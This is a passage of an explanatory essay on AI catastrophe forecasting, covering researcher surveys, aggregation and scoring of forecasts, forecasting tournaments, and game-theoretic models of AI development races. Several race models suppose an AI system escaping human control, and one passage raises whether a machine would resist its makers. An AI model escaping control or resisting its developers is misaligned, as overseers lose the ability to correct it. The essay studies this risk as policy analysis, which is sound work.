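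Most of the invited researchers did not reply, so the surveys have missing data of their own. In 2023, about 47 per cent of those who answered the most general question put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 per cent or more. Without assumptions about the 85 per cent who did not reply, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 7 to 92 per cent.

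In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives reasons for a much narrower range. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. The last result is the best evidence, because people who have hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken part out of worry. Dismissive researchers may still have thrown the invitation away, though Grace knows of only a few who did.

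Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from people at an event at Harvard to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median fell in the 40 to 60 per cent range, about ten times the researchers' figure, though they had chosen to attend and were answering more than two years after the researchers. Even among researchers, forecasts varied with background. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations did not predict researchers' dates, so the survey's organisers had no obvious way to pick out the better judges.

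### Wording the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every job, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the two questions differed. People answering the question about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while people answering the one about jobs first answered questions about four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. Perhaps thinking about a surgeon makes full automation seem further off. Depending on which forecast they cited, a politician could truthfully say that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people by the 2040s, or that they don't expect it for almost a century.

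Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The organisers asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance of an event would reach 50 per cent, and the other half for the chance of it happening within a given number of years. A person with a settled view would give equivalent answers to both. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

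The extinction questions have a similar problem. The median answer was 5 per cent for AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10 per cent for "human inability to control" AI causing the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each question, but the means differ by 3.2 points, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The medians in the 2022 survey had the same pattern. People probably find a disaster more believable when the question includes a cause.

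Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among American college graduates. Some participants first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the ordinary way. Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same error on this scale. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million would probably type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers. These are fair points, but nobody can say which format produces more accurate estimates.

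It is also unclear which outcomes the respondents had in mind. Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses, because "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes outcomes in which everyone is alive. Newspapers that report the result as a 5 per cent chance of extinction may be misstating what many respondents meant.

### Combining the answers

For dates, the organisers collect three points from each person, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and fit a smooth curve to them. They then average the curves and find the year at which the average reaches 50 per cent. A large sample makes that average more precise, but it doesn't mean the respondents agree.

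For a single probability there are several ways to combine answers, and they can differ widely. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The mean is 17 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. A third method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three sets of odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean:

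(0.001 × 0.0101 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0216

Odds of 0.0216 correspond to a probability of about 2 per cent.

Each method is sensitive to different forecasters. The mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic one. If the most optimistic forecaster switches from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the mean and median barely change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.2 per cent, a tenth of its earlier value.

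Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of three forecasters understands the problem but nobody knows which, the mean makes sense, because each has a one-in-three chance of being that person. If all three know roughly the same things and make random errors, an extreme answer deserves less weight, which favours the median. Nobody knows which description better fits AI risk forecasts. In 2023, the median answer to the general extinction question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minister who heard only the mean would think the risk about three times as large as one who heard only the median.

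### Scoring forecasts

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, researchers can score the forecast. The most common method is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the event a 5 per cent chance scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, if it happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave it a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25 either way.

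One very bad score therefore shows little about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of twenty events and one of them happens, as expected at that probability. The average score is 0.0475, much better than the 0.25 of someone who says 50 per cent every time, even though the forecaster scores badly on the event that happened. An AI catastrophe would be a single question, with no such set to average over, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

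### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to work around this problem. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with specialists and paid them to forecast and to persuade one another. They worked alone at first and then in teams, exchanging written arguments over several months. For questions that nobody could settle in time, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They hoped that people who expected their colleagues to think hard would do best by thinking hard themselves.

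The journal version of the 2023 survey paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives the tournament's median forecasts of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals for the medians.

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (0.10–0.75%) |
| AI experts | 3% (0.49–10%) |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% (1–4.03%) |
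| General existential risk experts | 4.75% (1.9–14%) |

The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters, but there were few AI experts, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Debate hardly narrowed the gap, and according to the tournament's report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

The institute then held a smaller, more intensive discussion among 22 people, which it reported in 2024. Those worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by one point. The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30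 per cent chance of very bad effects from AI and the worried group 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was about how fast the world can change, which participants had views on long before they thought about AI.

A track record might help settle whom to believe when debate cannot. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts that had come due. Participants had estimated the chance that by 2025 an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had said 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several tests of language and mathematics, the superforecasters by more. Over all the short-range questions, though, the two groups were about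 equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had little relation to how likely they thought extinction was. The track record therefore gave no reason to prefer the higher estimates of extinction to the lower ones.

The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that compare the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists with those of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

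One of the panel's results needed a correction almost at once. The panellists read short scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the first report presented their answers as the probability of each. Critics pointed out that the panellists had been asked a different question. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the report now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will say in 2030 that events most closely resembled the rapid scenario. That figure could reflect a 23 per cent chance that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, or a certainty that events will be ambiguous enough for 23 per cent of them to choose it, and a government would prepare quite differently for each.

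### What has happened since

The AI researchers' forecasts have failed most clearly in mathematics. In 2016 they expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years. In 2023 they gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification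 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof came three years after the survey instead of 27, and together with the Olympiad result it suggests that forecasters had badly misjudged mathematics. Two facts qualify this. A 50 per cent date of 2050 also leaves some chance of a much earlier one, and Claude had human help. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

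Evidence on longer tasks supports the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is roughly 167 hours, so if the doubling continued from 27 hours, models would reach month-long tasks in less than ten months. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a good machine learning paper. METR's tasks are much shorter than most research projects, so that forecast has not failed yet, but it looks much too late. Extending the trend is the kind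 of crude rule that beat Tetlock's experts, although such rules fail when a trend stops.

Some forecasts also expected progress too soon. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed this in the future. The journal version compares the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with later answers, in which researchers had moved 15 of the tasks further into the future.

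Some people have forecast AI progress well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one group's median forecasts of scores on five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same group had given more than a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on the test scores does not establish that their forecasts of those outcomes are reliable.

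A forecast of catastrophe has at least two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose Ann puts the two parts at 40 per cent and 1 per cent, which gives 0.4 per cent overall. Ben puts them at 80 per cent and 25 per cent, which gives 20 per cent. Very capable AI then arrives. This settles the first part, on which Ann's forecast was less accurate than Ben's. But she need only raise her overall estimate to 1 per cent, while Ben raises his to 25 per cent, so most of their disagreement remains.

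Capability forecasts are still some help with the second part. If powerful AI arrives decades early, people have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Ann should take that into account, and she might also wonder what else she has misjudged about AI. But proving a theorem is not evidence that a machine would resist its makers, and having one capability does not even guarantee having the next. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that some AI systems can already improve their own ability to modify themselves, but this does not by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

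### Should governments use the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or by calculating from a theory. Nothing that has happened is similar enough to AI extinction for the first method to work. The second works tolerably well for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a huge one will come. No comparable theory exists for AI, and models that estimate only when transformative AI will arrive give median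 dates from 2052 to after the year 3000. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the report's chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record is enough to justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons. Skill at predicting elections need not carry over to extinction, they argue, and ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who rounds anything below 1 per cent up to 1 per cent. If both answered questions of every kind, identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under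 the Brier score.

This is right about overall scores, but an examiner could look at the low forecasts separately. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and those forecasts are accurate, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An examiner who finds that none happened can begin to suspect exaggeration, so the fault is easier to find than the thought experiment implies. The harder problem is that a person's record on other kinds of rare events, such as bank failures or earthquakes, may be no guide to how they judge AI.

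Their objection is also political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "experts feel it is 5 per cent" does not count as an explanation. Their example is rules against releasing AI models openly, which would certainly burden companies and users, while the estimate of the risk is a guess. Their wider complaint is that the numbers make speculation look like measurement. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can be useful if the questions are clear.

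Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides to speed up a technology is guessing that the dangers are small, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. She would rather rely on the guesses of thousands of informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also points to a more modest use of the surveys. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false, almost regardless of how accurate the 5 per cent figure is.

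One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They advise choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for small or reversible harms but less persuasive for permanent ones, since the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it either.

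Another reader pointed out that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, and a single probability of catastrophe doesn't contain that information. Neither side deals with this difficulty. Suppose two advisers both put the probability at 5 per cent, but one thinks a licensing law would cut it to 2 per cent and the other thinks the law would drive development abroad and raise it to 8. They would give opposite advice despite making the same forecast. For asteroids, the baseline is easy to define as what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that build it also try to make it controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who says 5 per cent has already made some assumption about how hard the companies will try.

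## What do mathematical models of AI races show?

Formal models are suited to studying how a new law would change the risk of catastrophe, which a forecast of catastrophe leaves open. The modeller can change the law or the rival and work out how the competitors would then behave.

Models also suited both sides of the argument about method. Political scientists accept deduction as a way to develop theory, and since the Cold War they have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study deterrence and arms races. People worried about AI needed a method that did not require a past case. But a model of an AI race can have no errors in its reasoning and still not describe any race that will happen.

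### A race between two teams

Most later work starts from a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

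A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team builds safe AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To win, the laggard must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety has to be below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind if

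(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

With a lead of 0.4 and e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance is 20 per cent. A leader who tried for 0.9 when e is 0.5 would lose, because the laggard could then win with safety just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.45 it would get if the leader won. With no lead, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

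The 60 per cent figure holds only if a rival is indifferent between a catastrophe and a safe victory for the other side. Few governments would admit to that preference, although some might act on it. In the model, no one can regard a disaster as worse than the worst possible defeat, and this restriction is important.

### Why more knowledge can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

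| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it has less reason to do it. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut corners if they are close in capability.

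In the right-hand column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Capability matters so little there that a team that knows nothing about its rival always takes large risks, while with public knowledge, a team that is clearly ahead can take fewer. So even in this simple model, whether openness makes the race safer depends on µ and e.

The model's safest case is also its oddest, but Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that it was close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources and had no idea how hard AI would be to build. The case is less realistic now that companies regularly publish their systems' test results.

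In most versions of the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because adding teams then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks.

### When luck can decide the race

In that model the smallest advantage settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this assumption. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

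1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the state in front wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins, and the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues.

The effect is clearest for two equally capable states. The equations then give each state a safety level of 2/(m × e), again capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero if m is 2, 56 per cent if m is 5 and 78 per cent if m is 10. The earlier result that disaster is certain between equals therefore depends on assuming that even the smallest lead decides the winner.

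Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Public information lets a competitor that is far behind learn that it has no realistic chance and stop taking risks, but it also shows close rivals that they are close. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information made the race more dangerous when decisiveness (m) was above about 6 and safer when it was below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more secretive near the end of the race.

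To follow this advice, a government must know how near the finish is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it from how confidently people expect rapid progress. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models might make states cut corners needlessly, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Researchers' forecasts have since moved earlier, so by the same reasoning the case for openness is now weaker.

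In a version of the model where the loser's system can also cause a disaster, every state takes less care, because its precautions protect against only part of the danger. This version may be more realistic, since a company that comes second does not usually switch its system off.

### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race over time between two states. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to cause a disaster. The danger disappears at the top level, so both states would like to reach it before deploying, but a state that waits may lose the race.

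In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. Behaviour depends on the risk from the powerful version:

| Risk from the powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it at once |
| About 17–20% | The laggard waits and the leader uses the cautious version |
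| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the cautious version |

If safety researchers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, the states switch from waiting to deploying immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Drivers behave similarly when they go faster because their car has better brakes. In this model, safety improvements are sure to help only when states would deploy the powerful version anyway. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones.

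That is uncomfortable advice for a field that exists to produce safety research. It depends on states knowing the risk and responding to it sensibly, and a government that did not know about the 21 per cent would not wait because of it. The table also assumes that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. The advice is weaker for bitter enemies, because they are more likely to deploy whatever the risk, and for them safer technology means fewer disasters.

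The other main result, from Stafford and colleagues, is that a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. In the 2013 model, close races are the most dangerous kind. A state that is behind can compete only by using technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader always wins in the 2013 model, so a desperate laggard matters only because the threat it poses limits the leader's safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard may win, or cause the disaster, while it is still behind.

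An outside country could therefore argue for helping the laggard catch up or for helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing either policy on the model, and think it may be better to reduce enmity. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the prize for winning is large, the bargain prevents a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is in a middle range.

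### Could a pause be in a state's own interest?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalises the idea. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) In its model, each state tries to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety slows capability. Safety therefore falls to the lowest workable level. The model's assumptions all but guarantee this result, because the states' objective leaves out the harm from a catastrophe.

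In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it believes the other will show restraint, and races only out of fear that the other won't. The difference matters for policy because reassurance can end a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each description applies to superintelligence. In their model, a state either races or pauses to make development completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states suffer a loss of C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the catastrophe to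 be worse than total defeat.

Let r be the risk from racing and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. For two equally capable states, their condition for a mutual pause to hold becomes

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) / 2r − 1.

A higher threshold applies to a state that must decide whether to pause while its rival races. With their formulas, the two thresholds for equal rivals are:

| Assumptions | Mutual pause holds if C is at least | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is at least |
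|---|---|---|
| W = 1, r = 15%, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Less dangerous racing (r = 5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9, even without an agreement. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. If C is zero, as it effectively is in the 2013 model, no pause between equally matched states is stable under any of these assumptions.

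A lead can make a pause less stable. Suppose C is 2, one state is ahead by 0.2, and the other numbers are the same as in the top row. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard prefers to race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance. The same two states could have kept a mutual pause if neither were ahead.

Most people would consider human extinction far more than 8.9 times as bad as winning a technology race is good. If leaders agreed and also accepted the 15 per cent figure, the model implies that they would stop today without a treaty. They have not stopped, so either they think the risk is much smaller or the model leaves out something that motivates them. Roussel and colleagues favour the first explanation and argue that concern is rising. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the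 declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed.

This evidence consists of public statements, and leaders have also said the opposite. In September 2026, for example, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that puts W near 1, which raises both thresholds. Roussel and colleagues also estimated the 15 per cent from expert surveys, so the model is still subject to the problems of elicitation. Their figure is well above the usual median for extinction.

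### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy its system if the state does not. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it, so it does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone if anybody deploys, and the winner gets a prize worth 1. The rival is certain to deploy. A state that waits can expect −15, and a state that also deploys has an even chance of the prize and can expect −14.5. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the figures become −150 and −149.5, so deploying is still better by 0.5.

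Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy AI at an expected loss a "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Small disasters would not stop the race either, because the prize would remain. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or making the winner share the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could enforce liability after an extinction, but argues that it would still deter developers beforehand.

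In contrast, the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the states in the RAND model choose before the race begins. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, finds that adding accumulating existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

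The underlying disagreement is whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses may still win the race, and if it wins there is no danger. Both assumptions are extreme, since a pause would probably remove some of the risk and a rival's plans would probably depend partly on what it saw the other side doing.

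*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms, rather than states, that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and success becomes riskier. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some circumstances, a cautious public competitor can help, and so can mergers, as Armstrong and colleagues also found. The finding on mergers might conflict with regulators' usual practice of breaking up dominant firms.

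### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States could try to enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this form of deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Roussel and colleagues cite it among the mechanisms that might bring both sides to a pause.

The condition for this to work is simple to write down. Let G be what a state would gain from winning, L what it would lose if its rival sabotaged the project, and f the chance that the rival notices the project and disables it in time. The threat deters if

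f × L > (1 − f) × G, or equivalently f > G/(G + L).

For the threat to deter, f has to be above 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and above 80 per cent if the gain is four times the loss. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project and, having noticed, an 80 per cent chance of disabling it, f is 64 per cent, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. So the threat is less likely to deter as the gain grows relative to the loss, and the proposal is meant for the situation where the gain is largest.

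The chance of noticing a dangerous project may be low. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its capabilities are often misjudged. A state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The formula also assumes that the rival would carry out its threat, even though sabotage might start a war. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its work and hurry, which would make the race worse.

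Two of the same philosophers were more open to deterrence in an earlier paper. *Against Racing to AGI* offers international cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" as alternatives to racing. This caution seems right, since the proposal depends on intelligence capabilities that outsiders can't check.

### War as a way for the race to end

Rendall and colleagues use international relations theory to argue, in prose, that a race for superintelligence carries three dangers: a state may be overtaken by its rival, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the technology. Most of the race models include the dangers of being overtaken and of losing control, but none of those described so far lets one competitor attack another.

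Rendall and colleagues think war could become more likely in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. If the balance of power is hard to measure, both sides may believe they would win. A state may also strike early because it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues also present counterarguments. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others think spies would soon erase any lead, but fear of a lead can cause a war even if the lead would have been worthless.

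Adding war to the models makes it more dangerous to be ahead, because the laggard's last chance to attack comes when the leader is about to win. This weakens the argument that a large lead is safe because it lets the leader take precautions.

Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. But in the 2013 model, a leader that took more safety precautions than Δ/e allows would lose the race to a less careful rival. Their advice is easier to defend given their belief that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That belief concerns a government's intentions, so it can't be checked with algebra.

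### Can anyone test these models?

The parameters are very hard to measure. Even the lead, Δ, can't be read directly from a comparison of two systems' test scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.4 means that the leader could raise its chance of a safe outcome from zero to 40 per cent and still finish level with a rival that took no precautions. Converting test scores into that number would require knowing how much a month of delay improves safety, and Dafoe's agenda gave only a very wide range for how much developers must give up for safety. Enmity is also hard to measure, because leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much they would mind losing.

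Spending is easier to measure, and it bears on whether a race model is appropriate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race. Even if he is right, there could still be a race between companies.

Researchers can also check whether people behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play as competing companies. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them a larger immediate payoff. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got furthest won 100 units. A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback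 and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The payoffs may partly explain this, because a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would beat an opponent who always played Safe, while running a risk of only 10 per cent even in the 90 per cent group. A sensible player might therefore play Unsafe once in either group.

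The finding in the title came from looking at the data afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, for a player who was level and had just played Safe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest a slight association in the opposite direction. The title uses the word "drives", but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, not causal effects.

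The experiment also leaves out the main danger in the models, a disaster that harms everyone. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so players never had to decide whether to endanger a rival, or whether to hold back when a rival might cause a disaster anyway. Researchers could fairly easily add a shared loss, and they could randomly vary whether players see each other's progress. This would test the models' predictions about information, at least for people playing for small sums.

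### What to do with opposite advice

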